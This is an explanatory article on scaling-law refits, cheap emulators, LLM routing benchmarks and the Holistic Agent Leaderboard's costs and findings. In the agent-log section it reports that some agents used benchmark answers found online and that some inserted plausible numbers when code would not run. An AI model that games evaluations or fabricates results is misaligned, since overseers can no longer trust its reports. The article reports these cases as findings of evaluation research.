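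The group, from Epoch AI, downloaded the paper and converted it to SVG, a format that stores images as lists of shapes. They could then read the exact coordinates and colour of every dot. They used the axis labels to convert the coordinates into model sizes and FLOPs. One axis had no tick marks, so they assumed each label was centred on its value. They converted colours into losses by reading the chart's colour scale pixel by pixel. The scale has only 256 shades, which limits the precision of the losses to about 0.01.

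This gave them 245 of the more than 400 original runs. They left out five with unusually high losses, all from models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the formula to the other 240. Like Hoffmann and colleagues, they minimised the Huber loss, a measure of error that gives outliers less influence than squared error does.

| | DeepMind's fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
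|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

At Chinchilla's compute, the refitted law gives an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind used, and all three approaches to estimating the optimum now agree.

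One of two mistakes that made the published formula fit badly was rounding β to 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues found the more precise value, 0.2849, only in comments that Hoffmann and colleagues had left in the paper's source file. Because β is an exponent on a number as large as 100 billion, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13%. Correcting it removed most of the misfit but did not fix the wrong advice about model size.

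The other mistake was in the fitting itself, and it was visible in the confidence intervals. DeepMind's interval for a ran from 0.454 to 0.455. The refit's standard error of 0.018 gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the width of DeepMind's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would take 600,000 runs, 2,500 times as many as the refit used, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

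After the first version of the replication appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, confirmed the cause on Twitter. The group had averaged the error over all the runs instead of adding it up. Averaging does not move the minimum, but it makes each improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the fitting program stopped too early. The same mistake made the confidence intervals too narrow. The group had calculated them by repeatedly drawing random samples of their runs and refitting the formula to each one, but every refit stopped near its starting point, so the results hardly varied.

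The recovered data were incomplete and slightly imprecise, so they would have left room for doubt without Borgeaud's confirmation. Even with it, they don't determine every value in the formula, because many combinations of A, B, α and β fit the same runs almost equally well. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, B rose to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, while a stayed at 0.512.

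The refitted law also lets us estimate the effect of following the wrong advice. It predicts a loss of 1.974 for the best split of Chinchilla's compute and 1.977 for the 41-billion-parameter model. Closing that gap would take about 13% more compute, worth millions of dollars on the largest runs, but the gap would be very hard to notice by looking at finished models. A company with many users might even prefer the smaller model, since it is cheaper to run.

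Later checks mostly support DeepMind's main conclusion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in several ways and found that its advice still held. However, Approach 2 has its own weakness. It finds the bottom of each curve by fitting a symmetrical parabola, but the real curve is not symmetrical. Open-Athena's *scaling law analysis*, a project that tests fitting methods on noise-free artificial data, found systematic errors from this mismatch and from testing a range of sizes that was too wide or off-centre.

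### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the exponent a at 0.88. Under their law, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model 7.6 times as large on only 1.3 times as much text. At Chinchilla's compute, the optimum is about 3.8 trillion parameters and 26 billion tokens. They also published a version corrected for inefficient batch sizes, with an exponent of 0.73, which still puts the optimum above 800 billion parameters. Their work influenced the size of GPT-3 and several models after it.

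Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the discrepancy on Kaplan and colleagues' learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so the learning rate was still high when the shorter runs ended. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's result with small models, then changed one part of the method at a time until they reached Hoffmann's. They analysed more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text.

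| Method, each row adding to the last | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the schedule to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser, constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

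The last column gives the range over all the compute budgets tested. The range narrows almost to a single number in the final row.

The largest correction comes from counting the compute used by the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out. This layer turns the network's calculations into a probability for every possible token. It accounts for about 10% of the compute in a large model but about 90% in the smallest ones, so omitting it made small models appear to need much less compute than they did.

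The warmup is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises from zero to its peak. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For the smaller models, the best length for the whole run was no longer than that, so they needed extra text to finish the warmup. Porian and colleagues shortened the warmup to one token per parameter.

Correcting the learning-rate schedule, DeepMind's proposed explanation, changed the exponent by only 0.03. Tuning the optimiser had a larger effect. With the original batch size of about 524,000 tokens, the smallest models received only a few hundred updates per run, so Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and another optimiser setting separately for each model size. They reached DeepMind's exponent with a constant learning rate, which rules out the schedule as the main cause.

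All three important flaws hurt small models far more than large ones. An error at the small end tilts the fitted line, so predictions get worse the further the line is extrapolated, whereas an error that affected every size equally would shift the line up or down. Small experiments therefore need the most careful tuning. Porian and colleagues tuned only models of up to 220 million parameters and trained nothing near Chinchilla's size. Still, their final fit predicts an optimal model size within 15% of Chinchilla's at Chinchilla's compute, which is almost 4,000 times the compute they used for the experiment.

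That experiment took 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. An A100 running at a third of its advertised speed would need about 430 hours, which would cost about $830 at the November 2026 price. The real bill would be a few times higher, because small models use chips less efficiently and the tuning took slightly more compute than the experiment, but many university groups could afford it. Porian and colleagues also released their data, code and checkpoints, so anyone who doubts the result can check it without reconstructing the data from the colours of dots in a published chart.

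Other scaling studies have the same weakness. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of the field, found that the choice of formula, the training setup and the fitting algorithm can each change a study's conclusions, including the recommended number of tokens per parameter.

### Step Law: 3,700 runs to find two settings

If tuning can change a scaling law this much, researchers need good settings at every size before they fit one. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for a formula for these settings. The group, led by the Chinese AI company StepFun, trained 3,700 language models on a total of about 100 trillion tokens. This took nearly a million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and cost more than $1 million.

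They chose 18 combinations of model size and training length and, for each, trained models over a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. The sizes ranged from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and the lengths from 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. The best settings followed two formulas, which they named Step Law:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

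For a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Step Law gives a peak learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues left this combination out of the fit to test the formula on it. They trained 120 such models with different settings, and the formula's settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the lowest. Formulas from earlier papers gave losses 0.37% to 0.95% above the lowest, with the one from Porian and colleagues coming closest. At a loss of 2.3, the gap is about 0.002 for Step Law and 0.022 for the worst of the others.

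The test favours Step Law somewhat. All 120 models were trained with StepFun's learning rate schedule, which ends at the same very low rate whatever the peak. Most of the earlier formulas were derived using schedules that end at a tenth of the peak, and Li and colleagues show that ending there lowers the best peak rate. Some of the older formulas might have done better under the conditions they were made for.

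Li and colleagues promised to publish all the losses and checkpoints in stages. The losses can serve as a lookup table for testing ways to choose a learning rate and batch size, but they don't cover other settings in detail.

### An emulator for the study of scaling laws

*ScAn-Bench*, published in September 2026, is meant for researchers who want to study how people fit scaling laws but have no GPU cluster. Its developers trained more than 1,000 language models and more than 1,000 CLIP-style models of images and text, then fitted an emulator to each set of runs.

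The language-model emulator takes nine settings. Four determine the scale: the number of layers, their width, the number of attention heads (attention units that work in parallel) and the number of training tokens, from 200 million to 40 billion. The other five, including the learning rate, control the optimiser. A rule from Step Law sets the batch size from the number of tokens, so users cannot choose it. The CLIP emulator also takes nine settings and covers models with 2 million to 357 million parameters.

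Each run supplied two to ten checkpoints, giving 4,524 from language models and 8,024 from CLIP models, so the emulators can also predict the loss partway through training. Both emulators use TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from small tables of data. TabPFN beat four alternatives, most of them based on decision trees, in a comparison modelled on the one for HW-GPT-Bench.

A hundred queries to the language-model emulator take 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, while real training would take 3,519 GPU-hours. For CLIP models, the queries take 29 seconds instead of 420 GPU-hours. Collecting the data for both emulators took about 57,000 GPU-hours, nearly all on A100s and H100s, which costs about $140,000 at $1.94 and $2.80 an hour. Step Law took many times more GPU-hours. Its data cover fewer settings, but include far more runs for each combination of size and length.

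To test the emulators, the developers held back a fifth of the configurations, including all their checkpoints. The rank correlation between predicted and real losses was 0.95 for language models and 0.98 for CLIP models. For the final checkpoints alone, the emulators explained 77% of the variation in loss for language models and 96% for CLIP models.

The gap between 0.95 and 77% suggests that the language-model emulator makes a few very large errors. Its median error is 0.01, but its mean error is 0.08 and its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 0.27. Those figures would fit an emulator that was usually almost exact but was wrong by about 0.9 in one case out of eleven. The large errors may come from runs that failed because of extreme settings. The CLIP benchmark has a separate program that predicts which runs will fail and filters them out, but the language-model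 benchmark has no such filter.

For scaling laws, even the median error matters, because loss changes very little around the best model size. At 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the refitted Chinchilla law implies that a model a little more than half the best size has a loss only 0.014 above the minimum. An emulator with a typical error of 0.01 can easily put the minimum in the wrong place, unless its errors for neighbouring sizes are similar and cancel out.

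### Four ways of choosing the runs

*ScAn-Bench* uses its emulators to compare whole procedures for scaling analysis, from choosing the small runs to making the forecast. It allows language-model runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and requires predictions at 20 times that amount. For CLIP models, the limit is 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The targets lie within the range of the real training data, so each forecast can be checked against the emulator. The paper repeats everything with ten seeds.

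The four ways of choosing runs were DeepMind's Approaches 1 and 2, random search, and CARBS, a form of Bayesian optimisation that accounts for the cost of each run and stays close to the best settings it has found.

CARBS found good configurations fastest and gave the best estimate of the lowest loss achievable at each level of compute. But random search ended with a better configuration for both kinds of model. Approach 1 covered the widest range of losses and compute.

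The developers compared two ways to forecast the loss, the Chinchilla formula and a simpler power law like Kaplan's. Over all combinations, the Chinchilla formula did better. It has five adjustable values, including E, the loss that no amount of compute removes, so it can follow a curve that levels off. With runs chosen by CARBS, the Chinchilla formula was much better for CLIP models, but the power law was more accurate for language models. No combination of selection and forecasting methods was best in every case.

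Forecasting the best model size was harder. For a given compute budget, the best size under the Chinchilla formula depends only on the ratio αA/βB and the exponents, and runs that determine the loss well may leave these values very uncertain. For example, at Chinchilla's own size and training length, DeepMind's original faulty fit predicts a loss of 1.92 and the refit predicts 1.97. These losses differ by less than 3%, but the best model sizes calculated from the two fits differ by almost a factor of two.

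A more direct method is to find the best size at each small budget and fit a power law to those sizes. This worked well with runs from Approaches 1 and 2, which are designed to find those sizes, but badly with runs from CARBS, which were too similar to one another. With the Chinchilla formula, however, CARBS eventually gave the most accurate sizes. The forecasting method could therefore change which way of choosing runs appears best.

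The Chinchilla formula failed to predict the best size for CLIP models when the runs came from Approach 1. To test the formula as published, the developers deliberately kept the assumption that C is about 6ND, which does not hold for a model with separate networks for images and text. A researcher who corrected the compute estimate might get a much better prediction. The failure is still a useful warning, because people apply rules from language models to other kinds of model.

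The most ambitious test was to forecast every setting at once. The method fitted a separate straight line to each setting and ignored the connections between them. For CLIP models, the predicted configuration combined mismatched image and text networks and performed very badly. Random search supplied better data for these forecasts than CARBS did, whether the search budget was a tenth or half of the target compute.

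The developers repeated the main comparisons with a different type of emulator, and again with emulators fitted to two separate halves of the data. The methods ranked the same way each time, so the results probably do not depend on a quirk of TabPFN. However, all the emulators use data from the same training setup, so they would share any bias in it.

To avoid giving any method prior knowledge, the developers drew the optimiser settings for Approaches 1 and 2 at random, once per seed, and kept them fixed for every model size. Porian and colleagues had found that they needed to choose these settings separately for each size to reproduce DeepMind's result. The comparison therefore shows how Approaches 1 and 2 perform without tuning, which makes the results harder to apply because people who use these approaches on real models nearly always tune first.

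### From 20 times the compute to three million

Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the highest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is 3.2 million times the 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs of the largest language-model run in *ScAn-Bench*. *ScAn-Bench* tests one extrapolation by a factor of 20, and reaching GPT-6 Astra's compute from its largest run would take five more of the same size.

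Some leading models are closer in scale to the *ScAn-Bench* runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each, and many took far less. A model just under that threshold would still take more than 300,000 times the compute of the largest *ScAn-Bench* run. Outside estimates are incomplete, since about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure.

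The distance matters because the effect of a small error in an exponent grows with extrapolation. Porian and colleagues had an exponent of 0.571 on RefinedWeb before they tuned the optimiser and 0.497 afterwards. Suppose a researcher starts from the correct model size at their largest run, but extrapolates with 0.571 when the correct exponent is 0.497. After extrapolating by a factor of 20, their model is 25% too large. By the refitted Chinchilla law, this raises the loss at *ScAn-Bench*'s target by only 0.002, well below the emulator's median error. After extrapolating by a factor of 3.2 million, to the frontier, their model is three times too large and wastes about a third of its compute.

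Even a correct fit becomes imprecise when extrapolated this far. Besiroglu and colleagues found that at 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, their refit was compatible with ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's data included models with more than 16 billion parameters, far larger than any in *ScAn-Bench*.

The Chinchilla formula itself may also be slightly wrong. *Skaling* (2026) compared it with a modified version on a public collection of runs. The modification reduced the error from 0.77 to 0.41 for runs within the fitted range, but only from 2.46 to 2.32 for the most distant ones. When both formulas were fitted to a sparser, L-shaped selection of runs, the modified one had a much lower error on distant runs, at 1.57 compared with 9.82.

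Researchers can now test new scaling-law formulas on training runs that others have paid for. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* collected more than 5,000 training experiments from published papers and had an AI agent search for formulas that fitted them. The agent's formulas extrapolated more accurately than established formulas written by humans on all seven of the paper's tasks.

Developers could narrow the gap by publishing the losses of their large runs. OpenAI and Anthropic began to do so in late 2026, when each released a chart of its models' pretraining loss over time. Fitting the Chinchilla law to such data would also require each model's parameter count and number of training tokens.

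Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Predictions of scores on particular tasks are even less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

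## RouterBench: stored answers from commercial models

The resources described so far mostly save researchers the cost of training models. Stored answers can also save them the cost of querying trained models, for example in research on routing.

A router is a program that sends each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it well. It might send "What is the capital of Peru?" to a small model and a difficult tax question to one that costs fifty times as much. A router is cheap to run because only the chosen model has to answer, but it is expensive to develop. The developer has to pay for every model's answer to every question to find out which questions the small model could have handled and how often the router chose badly.

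For *RouterBench*, Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) paid for those answers once and published them. The group came from Martian, which sells routing, and two University of California campuses. Most of the 405,467 stored answers come from giving about 36,500 prompts to each of 11 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several open-weight models. These prompts come from well-known tests of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming. The remaining answers respond to 800 queries from users of an AI search company. Each row of the dataset contains a prompt, a model's answer, and the answer's score and price in dollars.

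### Scoring a router from the table

Suppose the table holds two models' answers to three questions, with prices in cents:

| Question | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, 0.02 | Right, 1.00 |
| 2 | Wrong, 0.03 | Right, 1.50 |
| 3 | Right, 0.02 | Wrong, 0.80 |

Always using the same model gets two of the three questions right, for 0.07 cents with the cheap model or 3.30 cents with the strong one. Perfect routing uses the cheapest model that answered each question correctly, so it sends only question 2 to the strong model and gets all three right for 1.54 cents. Calculating these results, or scoring any other router on the same questions, requires no new queries.

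In RouterBench's table, GPT-4 scored 82.8% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Perfect routing among the 11 models would have scored 95.7% for 7% of GPT-4's cost.

A real router has to choose a model before it has any answers. One of the routers that Hu and colleagues tested finds the 40 questions in its training data that are most similar to the new one, and estimates each model's chance of success, P, from how often it got those questions right. The router then picks the model with the highest λP − c, where c is the model's cost and λ is what the user would pay for a correct answer. If a cheap model has a 60% chance of being right and costs 0.02 cents, and a strong one has a 90% chance and costs 1 cent, the router picks the strong model when λ is above about 3.3 cents.

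The routers matched the best single models at similar or lower cost, but a baseline that picks between models at random in fixed proportions, regardless of the question, did about as well. For example, sending half of the MMLU questions to GPT-4 and half to Yi-34B, an open-weight model that scored 74.3%, would give about 78.5% accuracy for 54% of GPT-4's cost. The trained routers beat the best such mixtures on two of the tests, roughly tied on two and did worse on two.

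Hu and colleagues also used the table to study cascades, which send a question to a cheap model first and move to a more expensive one if a judge rejects the answer. They simulated the judge by randomly flipping some of the stored scores. Cascades did very well when the judge was wrong up to 10% of the time, but could get worse quickly above 20%. Testing each error rate with live models would have required a new judge and more queries.

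### What storage freezes

Everyone who uses the table scores their router on the same answers, so one router cannot outscore another by getting luckier replies. But the stored answers also hold constant several things that change in practice.

Prices are the easiest to update. The table includes the text of each prompt and answer, so a user can count the tokens and apply new rates.

The wording of the prompts is harder to change. Claude 2 scored 42.1% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage, while the older Claude 1 scored 84.1%. Hu and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 often declined to answer when it was uncertain. A different prompt might have produced more answers, but finding out would require new queries, and researchers cannot run those once a developer withdraws a hosted model.

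The table also has only one answer from each model to each question. If a model solves a problem six times out of ten, the table records either a right or a wrong answer, and a router trained on the table treats that one result as the model's ability.

This makes perfect routing look better than it is. WinoGrande, another of the tests, has two possible answers to each question. If 11 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.95% of the time, and perfect routing would always pick that model. In RouterBench, perfect routing scored 100% on this test, while GPT-4 scored 85.8%. On a set of school mathematics problems, where lucky guesses are rare, perfect routing scored 74.8% and the best single model 66.4%. Some of the gap between perfect routing and single models is therefore real, but no router could close all of it, because part of it comes from lucky guesses.

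Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4 and Claude 2, but at least three papers from July 2026 still used the older models' answers. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studied routers that learn while in use and see only the chosen model's score. The table suits this because researchers can hide the other models' scores from the router and still use them to calculate its regret. On RouterBench, the paper's method improved the balance of accuracy and cost by an average of 2.3% over the best competing router that learned in the same way.

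In *When is Routing Meaningful?*, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) measured how differently the models in the table behave. Four models accounted for most of the variety, so a test with all 11 is less diverse than it sounds. They also found that routers based on similar past questions often changed their choice of model when someone reworded the question. This test required no new answers from the models because it used only the routers' choices. The table can't show whether the chosen model would answer the reworded question correctly.

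These findings about routing methods remain valid even though the models are old. But they are little help in estimating how much a company would save with current models, which depends on how far today's cheap models trail the expensive ones, and on which questions. Even the ranking of methods can change with newer models, as Tang, Hung and colleagues (2026) found in *VDAR-Router*. Their router describes the difficulty of a question in words and looks up past questions with similar descriptions. It had the best combined score for accuracy and cost on both RouterBench and a newer table, LLMRouterBench. RouteLLM came second on LLMRouterBench, but on RouterBench it scored 34.3, far behind the second-placed method's 42.2.

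The RouterBench lead in that paper is also partly due to weak competition. Three competing routers hardly routed at all. One had exactly the same accuracy and cost as always using the smallest model, and the other two came within 1% of the cost of always using the largest.

### LLMRouterBench: new models and a re-test

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) replaced the old answers with a table of about 391,000 results from 33 models on 21 datasets. Twenty of the models are open-weight with around 7 billion parameters, and the other 13 are large models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The group, led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, spent $2,772 on fees and used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

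Adding a model to such a table costs much less than rebuilding it, because only the new model has to answer the questions. GPT-5's answers cost $416, and those of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, cost $22. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers cost $769, although Google charged the same rates per token as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Gemini must have used many more tokens, so a router that estimates costs from list prices alone can be badly wrong.

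Li and colleagues then re-tested ten routers, nine from published research and one commercial. They trained the published ones on 70% of the questions and tested them on the rest, using five random splits. All five splits reuse the same stored answers, so they do not capture the randomness of the models' replies.

The best single small model averaged 68.0%. Four of the five routers scored between 70.3% and 71.9%, and the fifth scored below the best single model. Avengers, one of the top two, trains no neural network. It groups similar questions and uses whichever models did best on each group. Picking the best model for each dataset would have scored 73.1%, more than any of the routers. This suggests that the routers mostly learn to distinguish subjects, for instance by sending programming questions to a model that is good at programming. They are much worse at identifying the individual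 questions that only a few models can answer. When at most three of the 20 models were right, Avengers chose one of them only 24.6% of the time.

The results for the large models were more varied:

| Large models | Average accuracy | Cost of test questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 for everything | 66.0% | $126 |
| OpenRouter (commercial) | 49.7% | $82 |
| HybridLLM | 57.6% | $19 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59 |
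| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111 |
| GraphRouter, most accurate setting | 67.8% | $150 |
| Avengers-Pro, most accurate setting | 68.6% | $124 |
| Perfect routing | 85.7% | $23 |

Three of the six routers did worse than using GPT-5 for every query. Avengers-Pro did best, and at a different setting it matched GPT-5's accuracy for 31.7% less money. LLMRouterBench shares some authors with Avengers-Pro and tested it at 101 settings, compared with three for GraphRouter and one for RouteLLM. Readers can check whether the extra settings decided the result by trying more settings of the other routers on the stored answers, without paying for queries.

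The comparison also puts OpenRouter at a disadvantage. It chose from its own list of models, had no score on one of the ten datasets and, unlike its rivals, had not been trained on questions from the same datasets. Its poor result suggests that customers shouldn't assume a general-purpose router will suit their questions, but it is weak evidence about the quality of OpenRouter's method.

### Agents need more than a table

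LLMRouterBench includes 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software. Each model gets one attempt to write a solution, without tools. Software agents, by contrast, search through files, edit the code, run tests and try again, and a router could choose a different model for each step.

Each choice of model changes the next model's input. If a cheap model edits the wrong file at the third step, the model at the fourth step has to deal with that mistake. A complete table would need a run for every sequence of choices, which is nᵐ runs of a single task for n models and m steps, assuming the number of steps stays the same. Four models and nine steps give 262,144 runs, which would cost about $26,000 at ten cents a run. Shared logs of agents' work record only the paths those agents took, so they cannot fill the table.

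The price of a call also depends on which models handled the earlier steps. Providers charge less for rereading a conversation that a model has already processed, and switching models loses this discount. In one 13-step task, calling the strongest model at the ninth step cost 3.7 cents after cheaper models had done the previous steps, but would have cost 1.0 cent if the strongest model had done them. Routing still made the whole task 40% cheaper, but adding up separate prices from a table would have given the wrong figure.

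These examples come from *TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which combines a stored test with a live one. The stored test has 970 decision points from 520 tasks, including software repair, calls to other programs and meeting summaries. Each point includes everything the router would see before the next call and is labelled with the cheapest of four price tiers that is good enough for that step.

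To find the labels, Yang and colleagues started with tasks that a strong model had completed. They went through the steps in order, trying cheaper models at each one and letting the strong model finish the task. If the task still succeeded without taking more steps, they kept the cheaper model for that step. This method takes dozens of runs per task instead of hundreds of thousands, but it can miss savings that depend on changing several steps together.

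A router passes a stored task only if it chooses a good enough tier at every step, so long tasks are harder to pass. A rule-based version of the router UncommonRoute chose a good enough tier at 88% of the decision points but failed 39 of the 40 software tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, asked to act as a router, chose the top tier for only 7 of the 147 software steps that needed it and failed all 40 tasks.

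The labels are less certain than this strict scoring implies. Yang and colleagues repeated five of the stored steps three times each with identical inputs, and for four of the five, one of the three attempts failed. A label can also become wrong when a cheap new model can do work that used to need an expensive one. Checking for this requires rerunning the tasks.

In the live test, an agent works on real software problems, and the router picks a model for every call. The software supports 500 SWE-bench tasks, but the published results cover a fixed, non-random list of 100, all from two projects, Django and Astropy.

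| Method | Tasks solved | Model fees |
|---|---|---|
| UncommonRoute, trained on the stored labels | 75 | $25.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 for every call | 74 | $54.73 |
| SR-KNN (uses similar past requests) | 75 | $55.61 |
| UncommonRoute, rule-based | 73 | $172.56 |

A router trained on the stored labels solved about as many tasks as Opus at less than half the cost. A sample of 100 tasks is too small to rule out a real difference of several points in the success rate, but the saving is too large to dismiss as noise. UncommonRoute comes from Commonstack AI, which also hosts the benchmark's code and data, so an independent test on other software projects would be valuable.

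The rule-based version shows why the live test is necessary. The stored test scored it as failing nearly every software task, but it solved 73 of the 100 live tasks, almost as many as Opus. The two tests use different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. A live agent can also recover from a bad step by running software tests and trying again, whereas the stored test counts one inadequate choice as a failure of the whole task. The stored test correctly indicated that this router would cost more than using the strongest model throughout.

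A developer can therefore use the stored test to discard wasteful routers within milliseconds, then pay for live runs of only the few that remain. Those runs cost between $26 and $173 per router for 100 tasks. At the same average prices, running all 500 tasks ten times to average out random variation between attempts would cost between $1,300 and $8,600 per router.

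## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the price of testing agents

Testing an agent costs far more than testing a model on exam questions, partly because of how providers charge for long conversations. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent must resend the whole conversation at every step, including its earlier commands and the contents of every file it has opened. Providers discount this repeated text heavily, but there is more of it at each step.

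*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as $5.50 to read new text and store it for reuse, $0.22 to reread stored text and $22 for text the model writes. If each step of a task adds 2,000 tokens, 500 of them written by the model, a 50-step task costs about $1.61, including $0.52 for rereading. With 100 steps, writing and storage cost twice as much but rereading costs four times as much, for a total of $4.32. Park and colleagues found that rereading made up as much as 73% of the cost of long sessions.

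An agent is a model combined with a scaffold, the program that gives the model instructions and tools, carries out its commands and decides when to stop. Changing either the model or the scaffold can change both the agent's score and the cost of running it. Results also vary between attempts, because one wrong click early in a task affects everything that follows.

### Nine models on nine benchmarks

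For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested many agents in the same way and published the results. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks they chose already had results for four or more of their models with the same scaffold.

The Princeton-led group tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on benchmarks covering software repair, competitive programming, scientific work, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Running them in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours. The group released all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls.

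Even with this budget, the group skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, because they expected it to cost about $20,000. GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold solved 42% of those tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the BrowserUse scaffold solved 40% for $1,577. With 300 tasks, each score has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so the two agents may be equally good. The ninefold difference in cost is far too large to be chance, but it reflects both the model and the scaffold. Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, so neither scaffold gives a neutral comparison of models.

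Spending more on the same model often didn't help either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, telling a model to reason for longer left its accuracy unchanged or lower.

Scaffolds may affect accuracy less with newer models. Park and colleagues ran models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 100 programming and command-line tasks. With a bare scaffold that had only a command line and no general instructions, the models solved about as many tasks as with Claude Code or Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Those could cost twice as much to run as the bare scaffold. Scaffolds may matter more for web browsing, because they differ in how they show the model a page.

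### What the logs revealed

The most serious problem they found was in TAU-bench, which tests how an agent handles requests from airline customers. The benchmark's official code includes a scaffold that first shows the model some solved examples. After spending about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold, Kapoor and colleagues found that the examples included questions from the test, and they discarded all those results. They would have missed the leak if they had looked only at the scores.

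They found it with Docent, a program that uses a language model to search logs for behaviour matching a written description. When people checked samples of 31 to 49 flagged rollouts on three benchmarks, 87% to 100% of the flags were correct. Nobody measured how many cases Docent missed, so the true counts may be higher.

Some agents took shortcuts. On AssistantBench, a set of questions that require web research, agents came across the benchmark's answers online in eight cases, though some did not use them. On CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce the results of published papers, some inserted plausible numbers when the code would not run. Several agents on TAU-bench paid for flights with the wrong card. They scored zero for this, the same as if they had declined to book, which would have done no harm.

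Many failures were partly due to problems in the test environment, so an agent's score also reflects how well the surrounding software works. Obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing file affected 56% of failed rollouts on AssistantBench but only 2% of successful ones. On CORE-Bench, the figures were 40% and 11%.

On the day DeepSeek released a new version of its R1 model, the hosting company Together AI began serving it under the old version's name, so anyone who tested "DeepSeek R1" before and after that day unknowingly compared two different models. When a provider refused a request because too many had arrived at once, some scaffolds hid the error, and the benchmark counted the task as failed.

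Automatic grading can be wrong by a wide margin. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, scored 77.8% on CORE-Bench with the automatic grader and 95.5% after people checked the answers, according to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website. Princeton then declared the benchmark solved. The leaderboard has grown to 26,597 rollouts, but the group has stopped adding new models while it studies how reliably agents behave.

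### What one evaluation costs

The EvalEval Coalition, a research group, collected prices for many benchmarks in the April 2026 Hugging Face article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The medians below come from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), a separate analysis of the leaderboard's data.

| Benchmark | One evaluation | Range or estimate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
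| HELM | One language model on 42 sets of questions | $85 to $10,926 | – |
| TAU-bench Airline | One agent on 50 customer requests | $0.31 to $180 | $22 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 | $163 |
| Online Mind2Web | One agent on 300 web tasks | $5 to $1,610 | $276 |
| GAIA | One agent on 165 research questions | $7.80 to $2,829 | $140 |
| The Well | One network design on 16 scientific datasets | about $2,400 | – |
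| MLE-Bench | One agent on 75 data-science competitions | about $5,500 | – |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 AI papers | about $9,500 | – |

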